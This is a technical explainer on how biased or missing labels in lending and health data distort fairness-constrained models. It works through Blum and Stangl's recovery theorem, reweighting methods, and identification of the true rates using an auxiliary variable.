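The German credit dataset, a standard test case in fairness research, covers only customers to whom a bank had granted credit. Of these, 73% of those over 25 and 58% of the younger ones count as good risks, according to the figures in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*. Suppose these shares held for all the bank's borrowers, and that the bank had approved 80% of older applicants and 60% of younger ones. Depending on how many rejected applicants were good risks, the share of good risks would then be between 58% and 78% among all older applicants, and between 35% and 75% among all younger ones. These ranges overlap, so the younger applicants could have been the better risks overall.

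How serious the gap is depends on how the lender decided whom to approve. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents a causal graph in which a past decision can depend on both recorded covariates and information unavailable to a model. If loan officers used only A and V, and approved some people at every combination of the two, then borrowers' repayment can be used to estimate how refused applicants with the same A and V would have repaid. If officers also relied on an interview that left no record, the people they refused may have been worse risks than their files suggest. The interview would then be an unmeasured confounder of the loan decision and repayment.

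Missing records can produce the same approval rate as wrong ones. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, distinguish labelling bias, which turns some of a disadvantaged group's positive labels negative, from under-representation bias, which removes some of its positive examples. In the earlier history, the lender wrongly refused 60 of the 300 deserving applicants in group 0, and its records showed an approval rate of 24%. If it had decided every case correctly but then lost the records of 79 deserving applicants, 221 of the remaining 921 would have label 1, which is also 24%. Changing labels corrects wrongful refusals, but when records are lost, the remedy is to give the surviving positive examples more weight, because all the remaining labels are right.

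### When discrimination changes the outcome

Suppose the lender charges group 0 higher interest, and some borrowers default because they cannot afford the larger payments. The graph contains A → price → Y* and V → Y*. The file records these defaults accurately, so Y = Y*. Fawkes and colleagues describe a bank whose approval model passes its fairness tests while an older model sets the interest rates. They warn that such pricing can create an apparent difference in risk between groups, which the bank may then use to justify unequal lending.

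Write Y*(s) for whether a borrower would repay at the standard price and Y*(h) for whether they would repay at the higher one. If group 1 pays the standard price and group 0 the higher one, the recorded gap is

P(Y = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0)
= [P(Y*(s) = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y*(s) = 1 | A = 0)] + [P(Y*(s) = 1 | A = 0) − P(Y*(h) = 1 | A = 0)].

The first bracket is the gap that would remain at equal prices, and the second is the effect of the higher price on group 0. Both brackets contain the lost quantity, P(Y*(s) = 1 | A = 0), which is the repayment rate group 0 would have had on the same terms as group 1.

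The hospital data contain a possible example in people's health. At the same score, Black patients had systolic blood pressure 5.7 mmHg higher than White patients, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that these gaps correspond to differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30%, respectively. Their study did not estimate how much of this illness came from unequal care, but any that did is still real, and an analyst who adjusted it away would deny help to people who need it. Unequal care could therefore increase people's need and also make spending a misleading record of it.

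Guerdan and colleagues recommend the Oracle Test, a thought experiment that Alexandra Chouldechova and colleagues proposed. The user imagines a model that predicts the recorded label perfectly and asks what concerns would remain. A perfect forecast of spending would still send too few Black patients to the programme, and a perfect forecast of repayment at current prices would still leave group 0 paying the higher price. The test helps find problems that better prediction cannot solve, but it does not show which mechanism caused them.

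### The same gap with opposite corrections

Suppose a lender's records show that 90% of borrowers in group 1 have repaid, compared with 80% in group 0. Two different histories could explain this gap. In the first, everyone paid the standard price, but the lender's staff misrecorded 100 of group 0's repayments as defaults. In the second, the records are right, but the lender charged group 0 more.

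| Per 1,000 borrowers | A = 1, either history | A = 0, payments misrecorded | A = 0, higher price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded as repaid | 900 | 800 | 800 |
| Actually repaid | 900 | 900 | 800 |
| Would have repaid at the standard price | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Wrong labels | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The lender should change only the 100 labels if the problem was misrecording, and only the price if it was unequal pricing. In the second case, if it changes the labels but keeps charging more, it will expect 900 repayments from the next 1,000 similar borrowers and receive 800.

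A lender that does lower the price will need a forecast of 90%, the same figure that relabelling would have produced, but the two match only because of the numbers in this example. The lender needs to know how many real defaults a lower price would prevent, and for which borrowers, since those with large loans may benefit more than others. It can estimate this from evidence about price, such as the repayment of similar borrowers who paid different rates. It can't use an error model for this, because an error model estimates only how many recorded defaults were false.

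Tools for auditing models may miss the mistake. *Medicine After Death* (Akintande, Bigdeli and Feragen, 2025) presents a case study in which systematic label bias causes fairness methods and explainable AI (methods meant to explain a model's predictions) to produce the wrong interpretation and the wrong correction.

### Constant, varying and one-sided errors

Blum and Stangl assume that every positive label in the disadvantaged group has the same chance of turning negative. Because this error is constant and goes in only one direction, it lowers the recorded positive rate at every V by the same proportion and leaves the ranking of applicants within the group unchanged. Constant errors in both directions also preserve the ranking, as long as the error rates α and β sum to less than 1.

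A yes-or-no prediction can still fail. Suppose 60% of the best applicants in group 0 deserve a loan and the lender refuses a fifth of those who do. Only 48% of the best applicants in the group then have a positive label. That is less than half, so a model that minimises errors on the records will refuse them all.

Errors that vary with the covariates can also change the ranking of applicants. Suppose 60% of group 0 applicants deserve a loan in one town and 40% in another, but the lender refuses half of the deserving applicants in the first town and a tenth in the second. The recorded rates are then 30% and 36%, so the town with more deserving applicants ranks lower.

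Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, model undiagnosed diabetes. In their model, a person has diabetes when an unseen measure of severity passes zero, but uninsured people need more severe symptoms to get a diagnosis. The model allows missed cases but no false diagnoses. Even if the threshold for diagnosis is raised equally for all uninsured people, doctors miss a larger share of cases among those at lower risk. If the threshold is raised by 1 on the model's scale, and ignoring the model's small individual variations, doctors would miss 58% of cases among uninsured people whose true risk is 20%, but 26% among those whose true risk is 80%. Assuming a single error rate for all uninsured people would understate the risk of the first group and overstate that of the second.

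One-sided error means that recorded labels are wrong in only one direction, whether the error rate is constant or varies. This assumption is useful mainly because it makes some labels trustworthy. If the lender never approved an undeserving applicant in group 0, every recorded approval in that group is correct and only the refusals need checking. The assumption may be reasonable for diabetes diagnoses, where false positives may be rare, but it is less plausible for arrest records, because police can arrest people who committed no crime as well as miss people who did.

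### What the data can reveal

The records can show that some combinations of assumptions are false. Zhang and colleagues assume that Y* ⊥ A | V, that there is an auxiliary variable Z, and that errors only hurt group 0 and only help group 1. If these assumptions hold, then with X held fixed, group 1's recorded approval rate must be at least as high as group 0's at each value of Z, and both groups' recorded rates must change with Z in the same direction.

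Let Z be payment history and suppose, as before, that 80% of applicants with a good history and 20% of those with a poor one deserve loans. If the lender's only errors are refusing a fifth of the deserving applicants in group 0 and approving a tenth of the undeserving applicants in group 1, it approves 64% of applicants with good histories and 16% of those with poor ones in group 0, and 82% and 28% in group 1. These rates pass every check. They would also pass if the lender had made no errors and the rates were the actual shares of applicants who deserved loans, which would violate Y* ⊥ A | V. If the approval rate for good histories in group 0 had been 85%, at least one assumption would have to be false, but we could not tell which from the data.

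The file can also put an upper limit on a constant error rate. If α is the same for everyone in group 0, and α + β is below 1, no recorded rate in that group can exceed 1 − α. Suppose a lender approved 95% of the group 0 applicants with high incomes and spotless histories. If it refused the same share α of deserving group 0 applicants at every level of V, that share is at most 5%. If the analyst also knows that all the applicants with high incomes and spotless histories deserved approval, α is exactly 5%. Guerdan and colleagues use known cases like these, called *anchors*, to estimate error rates. If α can vary with V, the 95% approval rate does not limit α for applicants with lower incomes.

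Some combinations of parameter values fit the data equally well, however much data there is. In a simplified version of the arrest model that Mikhaeil and colleagues study, arrests equal aX + cY* plus noise, where X is the level of policing in a neighbourhood and Y* is criminal behaviour. If behaviour changes by b for each unit of X, arrests change by a + cb. Suppose c = 0.5 and arrests rise by 0.4 for each unit of X. Policing could add all 0.4 directly while behaviour does not change with policing (a = 0.4, b = 0), or policing could add 0.2 and behaviour the rest (a = 0.2, b = 0.4). For their full model, Mikhaeil and colleagues recommend using strong outside information about b, c and how much behaviour varies.

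A second measure of the target can help, as health records did in the hospital study. Guerdan and colleagues suggest training a model on one proxy and testing it on others that experts consider relevant. This test needs separate results for each group. In the hospital data, models trained on spending and on chronic conditions performed similarly well overall on each other's outcomes. They differed most in predicting spending, where the spending model's highest-ranked patients accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the chronic-conditions model. An analyst who looked only at overall performance could have concluded that the choice of label hardly mattered, although using chronic conditions instead of spending nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group.

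## What fairness constraints and reweighting can recover

A lender may suspect that it refused deserving people in group 0. Two methods from 2019 aim to train a good model without finding out which refusals were wrong. Blum and Stangl add a fairness constraint to the training, while Jiang and Nachum give some records more weight than others. Both need outside knowledge about Y*, usually that the two groups deserve approval equally often.

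### Why the true positive rate survives

Blum and Stangl's labelling-bias model assumes the constant, one-sided error described earlier. Every deserving person in group 0 has the same probability α of a recorded refusal, and the advantaged group's records are correct.

Suppose 50 of 100 applicants from group 0 deserve a loan, but 40% of those 50, chosen at random, are mislabeled as undeserving. A classifier accepts 40 of the 50 deserving applicants and 5 of the other 50. Because the mislabeling is random, the classifier accepts, on average, 16 of the 20 mislabeled applicants.

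| Group 0 | Classifier accepts | Classifier refuses | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target label 1 | 40 | 10 | 0.80 (true positive rate) |
| Target label 0 | 5 | 45 | 0.10 (false positive rate) |
| Recorded label 1 | 24 | 6 | 0.80 (true positive rate) |
| Recorded label 0 | 21 | 49 | 0.30 (false positive rate) |

The people who still have a recorded 1 are a random sample of the deserving, so the classifier accepts the same share of them. The people with a recorded 0 are a mixture of undeserving applicants and deserving ones whose labels flipped. If n₁ applicants deserve a loan and n₀ do not, and TPR and FPR are the rates on the target labels, then

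recorded TPR = (1 − α)n₁ TPR / (1 − α)n₁ = TPR,

recorded FPR = (n₀ FPR + αn₁ TPR) / (n₀ + αn₁).

In the example, the second line is (5 + 16)/(50 + 20) = 0.30, so an auditor would overestimate the classifier's false positive rate by a factor of three.

The recorded true positive rate is accurate only if the flips are unrelated to the features the classifier uses. In the lender's first test, the recorded rate in group 0 was 75% and the target rate was 62%, because the model approved only 6 of the 60 people whom the lender had wrongly refused. If those 60 had been a random sample of deserving applicants, the model would have approved about 45 of them, and both rates would have been 75%. If underwriters mostly turned away borderline applicants, the assumption would fail and the recorded rate would be too high.

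### When an equal-opportunity constraint finds the best classifier

Training under an equal-opportunity constraint means choosing, from all the classifiers with equal true positive rates in the two groups, the one that makes the fewest errors. The lender can measure rates and errors only on its recorded labels. Blum and Stangl proved that it will still end up with the best classifier, meaning the one with the fewest errors on the target labels, if all of these conditions hold:

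- The best classifier approves the same share of each group.
- It is wrong about the same share η of each group, η is below one half, and its errors fall at random. Together with the first condition, this gives the groups equal base rates, meaning that equal shares of them deserve approval.
- Group 1's records are correct and complete.
- In group 0, α is below 1 and is the same for every deserving person. Records may also be missing, as long as the chance that a record survives depends only on the target label.
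- The classifier can use group membership or infer it, the data are unlimited, and the training finds the exact optimum.
- Group 0 is not too large and the labels are not too noisy, in the sense of the two inequalities below.

Write m for group 0's share of the population, and k₁ and k₀ for the shares of its deserving and undeserving members whose records survive. The inequalities are

(1 − m)(1 − 2η) + m[(1 − η)(1 − 2α)k₁ − ηk₀] > 0,

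(1 − m)(1 − 2η) + m[(1 − η)k₀ − η(1 − 2α)k₁] > 0.

If no records are missing, the second always holds and the first reduces to 2mα(1 − η) < 1 − 2η.

In the proof, the best classifier has the same true positive rate in both groups. Flipping doesn't change that rate, so the classifier also satisfies the constraint on the records. Blum and Stangl then show that it only needs to be compared with two others, one that approves everyone and one that refuses everyone. For any other classifier that satisfies the constraint, there is one on a line between the best classifier and one of these extremes that makes no more recorded errors. Recorded errors change linearly along that line, so the minimum is at one of its ends. Under the two inequalities, both extremes make more recorded errors than the best classifier does.

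In an earlier example, 60% of group 0's best applicants deserved a loan, but the lender refused a fifth of those. Only 48% then had a positive label, so an unconstrained model refused all of group 0's best applicants. Suppose that 60% of the best applicants in group 1 also deserve a loan, that 40% of everyone else does, and that group 0 makes up 30% of applicants. Among 1,000 of the best applicants, 700 are from group 1, with 420 recorded approvals, and 300 are from group 0, with 144. A model under the constraint cannot refuse all of group 0 while approving the best of group 1. Approving all 1,000 matches 564 labels and refusing them all matches 436, so the model approves them, which is the right decision for both groups. Here η is 0.4 and α is 0.2, so the constraint works until group 0 exceeds 83% of applicants. Blum and Stangl also give conditions under which it works for any α below 1,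 for example when group 0 is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one third.

Equal base rates are the hardest of these conditions to accept. Blum and Stangl defend them with the example of crimes that groups commit about equally often but are arrested for at very different rates. In lending, whether base rates are equal may be the question an analyst is trying to answer. With recorded approval rates of 24% and 36%, equal base rates and correct records for group 1 imply that α is exactly one third, the breakdown value at which the lender's data stopped supporting a difference between the groups.

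Even with perfect records, the best classifier may violate equal opportunity, as *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) notes. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (2025) studies populations in which the best classifier is fair for every relative weighting of the two kinds of error. This requires the predicted chances among people with the same label to have the same distribution in both groups. The lender's payment-history example doesn't meet this condition, because the most accurate rule approved 90% of deserving applicants in group 1 and 73% in group 0. An equal-opportunity constraint would exclude that rule even if no labels had been flipped.

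### Equalised odds and demographic parity

Equalised odds fails because it also requires equal false positive rates. Suppose the classifier in the 100-person example performs equally well in group 1, where the records are correct. Its recorded false positive rate is 0.10 there and 0.30 in group 0, so it violates the constraint. To satisfy equalised odds on the records, a model would have to perform worse, for example by refusing deserving people in group 0 or approving undeserving people in group 1.

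Blum and Stangl also call demographic parity inadequate, but their worked example involves missing records. Half of each group deserves approval, the best classifier makes no errors, and half of group 0's deserving members are missing from the data. The classifier then approves half of group 1 but only a third of the people left in group 0, so it violates parity on the data.

Flipped labels alone don't cause this problem, because an approval rate does not depend on labels. If nobody is missing and the best classifier approves the same share of each group, it still satisfies parity. Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, derived a condition for demographic parity to recover the best classifier. With no missing records, it reduces to 2mα(1 − η) < 1 − 2η, the same as for equal opportunity. Their formula would also allow recovery in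 the example with missing records, where parity excludes the best classifier, so it is safer to rely on it only for flipped labels.

Under pure flipping, demographic parity fails when the groups' base rates differ. If 62% of one group and 44% of the other deserve loans, a perfect classifier approves the groups at those different rates, which violates parity. It still satisfies equal opportunity, because its true positive rate is 100% in both groups. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) gives the same warning for medicine, where the true frequency of a condition can vary between groups.

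### How far the theorem extends

Sharma and Deshpande proved that Blum and Stangl's two inequalities are necessary as well as sufficient, given the other conditions. If either fails, the constraint does not recover the best classifier. They also let the best classifier's error rate vary from person to person, rather than assuming it is the same for everyone. The rate must never exceed some limit below one half, and the base rates must still be equal.

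Their proof uses the fact that flipping and deletion preserve the ranking of people within a group. For group 0, if t is the chance that Y* = 1 given the covariates, the recorded chance is

(1 − α)t / [t + c(1 − t)], where c = k₀/k₁.

This rises with t, so the distortion changes the right cut-off but not the order in which people are ranked. The best classifier under a fairness constraint applies a separate cut-off to each group. The constraint recovers the right decisions if it puts both cut-offs in the gap between the people who probably deserve approval and those who probably don't.

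Real applicants rarely leave such a gap, because many have chances close to one half. Sharma and Deshpande propose two ways to handle this. One is to let the classifier abstain on uncertain cases, for a fixed penalty. If the best abstaining classifier satisfies equal opportunity on the cases it decides, training on the biased records under the same inequalities gives the same decisions on those cases. The other is to require that the best available classifier be robust, meaning that it stays the best when the label probabilities change slightly. If it can withstand a change of ε and no records are missing, their condition reduces to mα ≤ ε. With group 0 at 30% of applicants and a fifth of its deserving members refused, ε must be at least 0.06.

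The paper also considers bias that recurs, for instance when each year's decisions distort labels that earlier decisions had already distorted. If each round flips a fifth of the remaining positive labels, 67% have flipped after five rounds. In the example above, the constraint then works only if group 0 makes up less than about 25% of applicants, compared with 83% after one round.

### Reweighting by group and label

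Blum and Stangl's second remedy is to give group 0's recorded approvals more weight, so that both groups have the same ratio of positive to negative labels. If the recorded approval rates are 24% for group 0 and 36% for the other group, the weight is (0.36/0.64)/(0.24/0.76), or about 1.78.

Reweighting can correct a model's decisions without correcting its probabilities. Suppose that 70% of the best applicants and 30% of the others deserve loans in both groups, and that the lender refused a third of the deserving applicants in group 0. The records for group 0 then show rates of 47% and 20%, which reweighting raises to 61% and 31%. The model now approves the best applicants in group 0, as it should, but it still understates their chance of deserving a loan by nine percentage points.

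The remedy can also fail when labels flip and records go missing at the same time. Suppose group 0 has 800 people, of whom 200 deserve approval, and a classifier can perfectly separate them from the rest. If two thirds of the undeserving disappear from the data and half of the deserving have their labels flipped, 100 of the remaining 400 records are positive. The positive share is still a quarter, so the method makes no correction. But because half of the deserving people now have negative labels, a model that refuses all of them fits the records as well as one that approves all of them. An equal-opportunity constraint would still work here.

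### The closest-distribution method

Jiang and Nachum assume that the target labels satisfy a fairness constraint, such as demographic parity, and that the recorded labels are as close to the target labels as a given amount of bias allows. They measure closeness by *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different.

A standard calculation with a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ that represents the pull of the constraint, then gives the target labels an exponential form:

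P(Y* = y | V, A) ∝ P(Y = y | V, A) × exp{λc(A, y)}.

The function c describes the constraint. For demographic parity, c(A, 0) is 0, c(0, 1) is 1/m − 1 and c(1, 1) is −1, so the average of c over a model's decisions is group 0's approval rate minus the overall rate. With a yes-or-no label, the formula multiplies the odds of approval (the chance of approval divided by the chance of refusal) by the same number for everyone in a group.

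Suppose the multiplier for group 0 is 2. Each recorded approval then gets a weight of 2/3 and each refusal a weight of 1/3. If the lender approved 25 of 100 applicants with weak files, the approvals weigh 16.7 in total and the refusals 25, so a model learns an approval rate of 40%. Jiang and Nachum prefer weights to changed labels partly because a court might regard changed labels as falsified data. The weights also slightly change the mix of applicants the model learns from, because the 100 weak files weigh 41.7 in total, while 100 applicants with a recorded approval rate of 60% weigh 53.3. This matters little if the model is flexible enough to fit both kinds of applicant.

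The lender does not know λ, so a training loop searches for it:

1. Train a model with equal weights.
2. Measure how far its predictions violate the constraint.
3. Raise λ for a group whose approval rate is too low, or lower it if the rate is too high, in proportion to the violation.
4. Recompute the weights, retrain, and repeat from step 2.

If the model approves 24% of group 0 and 30% of all applicants, the violation is −0.06. With a step size of 1, λ becomes 0.06, and approvals in group 0 get e^0.06, or about 1.06, times the weight of refusals. Later rounds increase this ratio until group 0's approval rate matches the overall rate.

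### Does the assumption identify the target?

The exponential form of Jiang and Nachum's correction is right for missing records but wrong for flipped labels. When records disappear at rates that depend only on group and label, the loss multiplies the odds by a constant. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) proved in *How to be fair?* that when flipping depends only on group and target label, the recorded probability is a linear function of the target probability. The table compares two corrections that agree about weak files.

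| Group 0 applicants | Recorded approval rate | Target rate if the odds should double | Target rate if the lender refused 37.5% of the deserving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak files | 25% | 40% | 40% |
| Strong files | 60% | 75% | 96% |

For demographic parity, the closest-distribution assumption identifies Y* if the analyst takes it literally. Raising λ raises group 0's target rate and lowers group 1's, so the two rates can be equal at only one value of λ. Zhang and colleagues, who also compare reweighting with desert-based prediction in a simulation, doubt that the assumption identifies Y* at all.

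That value depends heavily on the assumption, however, because the same records are compatible with different target rates. Suppose two groups of equal size have no covariates and recorded rates of 24% for group 0 and 36% for group 1. The formula puts both target rates at about 30%, which implies that the lender also approved undeserving people in group 1. Blum and Stangl's assumptions put both rates at 36%. So does Jiang and Nachum's own training loop if the analyst lists only group 0 as protected, because the loop then leaves group 1's weights unchanged.

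For equal opportunity, the criticism is harder to answer. If the covariates determine who deserves a loan, the target labels have a true positive rate of 100% in both groups by definition, so assuming that they satisfy equal opportunity adds no constraint. Under equal opportunity, the function c also depends on Y*, and Jiang and Nachum replace it with an approximation that uses only group and recorded label.

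Favier and colleagues show that an analyst who knows the groups have equal base rates can still face a wide range of possible values for that rate. In their toy dataset of 90 men and 90 women, 56% of the men and 44% of the women have a favourable label. If labels may have been flipped in either direction, at rates that depend only on sex and target label, the shared target rate can be anything from one third to two thirds. They add that corrections of this kind only move each group's cut-off, and that identifying the right cut-off requires information from outside the data.

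### Experiments that corrupt labels on purpose

Jiang and Nachum (2019) tested their method on standard fairness datasets but scored accuracy against the recorded labels, so the tests cannot show whether the method recovers Y*. On the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, reweighting for demographic parity reduced the violation from 0.117 to 0.004 and raised the error rate from 14.2% to 16.5%, but some of the added errors may have been correct predictions of Y* where the recorded label was wrong.

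They got a clearer answer by deliberately corrupting labels in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2" and scored the models on correct labels. Ordinary training reached 88.2% accuracy, reweighting 96.2%, and training on the correct labels 97.9%. The test favoured reweighting because they told the method that 10% of the images should be twos. A lender would need to know the target approval rate to do the same.

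The 2025 paper *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* measured the damage that flipping does when nobody corrects for it. The researchers flipped 0%, 20%, 80% or 100% of the disadvantaged group's positive labels in the training and validation data, left the test labels alone, and trained each model ten times. The table gives the average gap in true positive rates, in percentage points, for six of their eight tasks. The last column shows how well the other features predict group membership, measured by AUC.

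| Task and disadvantaged group | No flips | 20% flipped | All flipped | Group left out of training | Predictability of group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income, women | 8 | 21 | 55 | 21 | 0.93 |
| Chest X-rays, women | 1 | 9 | 48 | 6 | 1.00 |
| Skin conditions, dark skin | 9 | 16 | 28 | 11 | 0.89 |
| German credit, aged 25 or under | 7 | 10 | 25 | 6 | 0.79 |
| COMPAS, Black defendants | 17 | 21 | 15 | 16 | 0.69 |
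| Employment, non-White people | 5 | 5 | 9 | 5 | 0.68 |

In the income data, flipping a fifth of the labels already more than doubled the gap. Blum and Stangl's model would predict this only if the labels were very noisy, because otherwise nobody in the model has a true chance of a positive label close to 50%. Real datasets contain many people whose true chance is between 50% and 62.5%, and flipping labels at this rate (α = 0.2) lowers their recorded chance to below 50%.

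The gap grew most where the features revealed group membership. In COMPAS and the employment data, the models could not easily tell the groups apart, so flipping labels also lowered the advantaged group's true positive rate. The small gaps there partly reflect harm to both groups. Removing the features that best predicted sex from the income data made the gap grow more slowly as more labels were flipped. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) derives a similar result for labels whose bias depends only on group, showing that a model is more likely to inherit the bias the more its features encode group membership.

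With a fifth of the labels flipped, the average gap was smaller in six of the eight tasks when the disadvantaged group was left out of training than when it was included, though some of the differences were well within the variation between runs. The tests also used only the original labels, which in COMPAS record rearrests that policing may already have distorted.

*Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) trained models to outline regions in 30,000 images of faces. It left the men's outlines intact and shrank the outlines for a chosen share of the women. As described earlier, when that share rose from half to three quarters, the measured gap between the sexes shrank while the true gap grew. A likely reason is that a model trained mostly on shrunken outlines learns to draw them, so it better matches the shrunken outlines in the test.

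They then tried several remedies, including penalties for violating demographic parity or equalised odds during training. The table gives the gap in accuracy in percentage points. Accuracy is measured against the clean outlines, or against the reference outlines for the cells and skin lesions.

| Training method | Faces, half of the women's outlines shrunken | Cell images | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
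| No correction | 5.5 | 4.4 | 19.6 |
| Demographic parity penalty | 5.6 | 3.4 | 13.6 |
| Equalised odds penalty | 5.7 | 3.6 | 13.9 |
| Learning each group's outlining style | 0.5 | 3.6 | 6.7 |

The penalties did not help with the faces. They narrowed the gap for skin lesions, but overall accuracy fell from 81.7% to about 80%. Shrinking an outline changes the labels only near its edge, so these errors depend on the features, unlike the random flips in Blum and Stangl's theorem. The equalised odds penalty also relied on false positive rates computed from the corrupted outlines.

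The last method gives the model each picture's group during training, so that it can learn how the annotators outlined each group. When predicting, the model treats every picture as if it came from the group with the better outlines. When the researchers shrank all of the women's outlines, this method reduced the gap from 21.0 to 8.9 points. Like Blum and Stangl's theorem, it needs one group with trustworthy labels. If the outlines for every group are biased, the model may reproduce the bias.

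## Recovering the fair decision with an auxiliary variable

In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues proved that a lender whose file contains a suitable auxiliary variable Z can recover the target rates without assuming that they are equal in the two groups. Their theorem gives the share of applicants who deserve a loan at each value of the covariates, the rate at which the lender wrongly refused one group, and the rate at which it wrongly approved the other.

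### The three assumptions

Let Z take two values, such as a poor payment history (0) and a good one (1), and let X be the other covariates. The theorem assumes the following:

1. Among applicants with the same V = (Z, X), the same share of each group deserves approval: Y* ⊥ A | V.
2. Errors run one way in each group. The lender never approves an undeserving applicant from group 0 and never refuses a deserving one from group 1. It also does not refuse every deserving applicant in group 0 or approve every undeserving one in group 1.
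3. Among applicants with the same A and X, Z helps predict Y* but does not affect the errors: Z ⊥ Y | (A, X, Y*).

Economists call the second part of assumption 3 an *exclusion restriction*. For the lender, it means that underwriters refuse the same share of deserving group 0 applicants whether their payment histories are good or poor. This is hard to believe because an underwriter who wants a reason to refuse someone will find one more easily in a poor history. A score from a credit agency that the underwriters never consulted would be a better auxiliary variable, since they could not have reacted to it. Mondal and Wang (2024), in *Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes*, give the example of a survey about job training. If a lottery decides who is eligible, eligibility affects who takes part but probably not who misreports whether they took part.

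Without assumptions, the lender has twelve unknowns and four equations at each value of X. Assumption 1 reduces the four target rates to two, τ₀ for applicants with poor histories and τ₁ for those with good ones. Assumption 2 sets four of the eight error probabilities to zero. Assumption 3 makes the other four equal in pairs, which reduces them to α, the share of deserving group 0 applicants whom the lender refuses, and β, the share of undeserving group 1 applicants whom it approves. The four remaining unknowns, τ₀, τ₁, α and β, can vary with X in any way.

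### Solving for the target rates

Write μ₀₁ for the recorded approval rate in group 0 among applicants with Z = 1, and similarly for the other three combinations. The four equations are

μ₀₀ = τ₀(1 − α),  μ₀₁ = τ₁(1 − α),

μ₁₀ = τ₀ + (1 − τ₀)β,  μ₁₁ = τ₁ + (1 − τ₁)β.

A system with as many equations as unknowns may not have a unique solution when the unknowns multiply one another, as Hu (2008) notes for a broader class of models in *Identification and estimation of nonlinear models with misclassification error using instrumental variables*. Here, simple division shows that there is only one solution.

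Suppose the lender approved 24% of group 0 applicants with poor histories and 48% of those with good ones. In group 1 it approved 37% and 64%. Dividing the two equations for group 0 eliminates α and shows that τ₁/τ₀ = 0.48/0.24 = 2. In group 1, the lender refuses only undeserving applicants, so its refusal rates are (1 − τ₀)(1 − β) = 0.63 and (1 − τ₁)(1 − β) = 0.36. Dividing these eliminates β and gives (1 − τ₁)/(1 − τ₀) = 4/7. Substituting τ₁ = 2τ₀ gives

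7(1 − 2τ₀) = 4(1 − τ₀), so τ₀ = 0.30 and τ₁ = 0.60.

The error rates are therefore α = 1 − 0.24/0.30 = 0.2 and β = 1 − 0.63/0.70 = 0.1. The lender refused a fifth of the deserving applicants in group 0 and approved a tenth of the undeserving ones in group 1.

The general solution uses the quantity D = μ₀₁(1 − μ₁₀) − μ₀₀(1 − μ₁₁), which is 0.216 in the example:

τ_z = μ₀_z(μ₁₁ − μ₁₀)/D,  1 − α = D/(μ₁₁ − μ₁₀),  1 − β = D/(μ₀₁ − μ₀₀).

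In terms of the unknowns, D equals (τ₁ − τ₀)(1 − α)(1 − β). If Z does not predict who deserves a loan, D is zero and the formulas divide by zero. If Z predicts it only weakly, D is close to zero and small errors in the recorded rates can change the answer a lot.

A graph makes this easier to see. Plot group 1's approval rate against group 0's, with one point for each value of Z. Under the three assumptions, the points lie on the line

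μ₁_z = β + [(1 − β)/(1 − α)] μ₀_z.

The line through (24%, 37%) and (48%, 64%) has a slope of 1.125. Where group 0's approval rate is zero, group 1's is 10%. Nobody deserves a loan at that point, so all of those approvals are undeserved, and β is 10%. Where group 1's rate reaches 100%, group 0's is 80%. Everybody deserves a loan there, so the other 20% are wrongful refusals, and α is 20%. The theorem therefore extrapolates from the applicants in the file to hypothetical groups in which nobody or everybody deserves a loan. The extrapolation is more reliable when the two observed points are far apart.

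The line also provides tests of the assumptions. If Z has three values, all three points must lie on it. Even with two values, the line must not imply a negative error rate. When a good history raises approval rates, β is negative unless

μ₀₁/μ₀₀ ≥ μ₁₁/μ₁₀,

which means that a good history must multiply the approval rate by at least as much in group 0 as in group 1. In the example, the ratios are 2 and 1.73. For α, the same kind of condition applies to refusals: a good history must cut the refusal rate by at least as large a proportion in group 1 as in group 0. Recorded rates can pass all the weaker checks that Zhang and colleagues list, described earlier, and still imply a negative β.

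### What earlier work could establish

Econometricians have used auxiliary variables to correct misrecorded data for decades, but often for a different problem. In *Identification and Estimation of Regression Models with Misclassification* (2006), Mahajan studied a yes-or-no explanatory variable that is sometimes misrecorded. He showed that a variable related to the true value but not to the recording error is enough to identify the regression. In *Estimation of Average Treatment Effects With Misclassification* (2007), Lewbel obtained a similar result for the effect of a treatment when the data misrecord who received it. *Identification of Regression Models with a Misclassified and Endogenous Binary Regressor* (2019) notes in its review of this work that Hu's result covers explanatory variables with more than two values.

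In those problems, the analyst also observes an outcome that depends on the true value. For example, if the data misrecord who has a degree, wages are further evidence of who really has one. The lender has no such evidence, because the misrecorded decision is itself the outcome. According to Mondal and Wang's review, Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton corrected misrecorded outcomes in 1998 by assuming that error rates are the same for everyone. Lewbel used a continuous auxiliary variable for the same purpose in 2000.

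Mondal and Wang let error rates vary with the covariates, and their method works even if Z has only two values, but it generally gives a range. In group 0, for example, wrongful refusals can only lower the recorded rate, so at least 24% of applicants with poor histories deserve a loan. The share of deserving applicants with good histories cannot exceed 100%, so α is at most 52%. Therefore at most 0.24/(1 − 0.52) = 50% of applicants with poor histories deserve a loan. The table applies the different assumptions to the lender's four rates.

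| Assumptions and records used | Target rate, poor history | Target rate, good history |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0, errors in both directions that Z does not affect, with rates summing to at most 1 | 0–50% | 32–100% |
| Group 0, wrongful refusals only, which Z does not affect | 24–50% | 48–100% |
| Group 1, undeserved approvals only, which Z does not affect | 0–37% | 43–64% |
| Both groups, assumptions 1 and 2 | 24–37% | 48–64% |
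| Both groups, all three assumptions | 30% | 60% |

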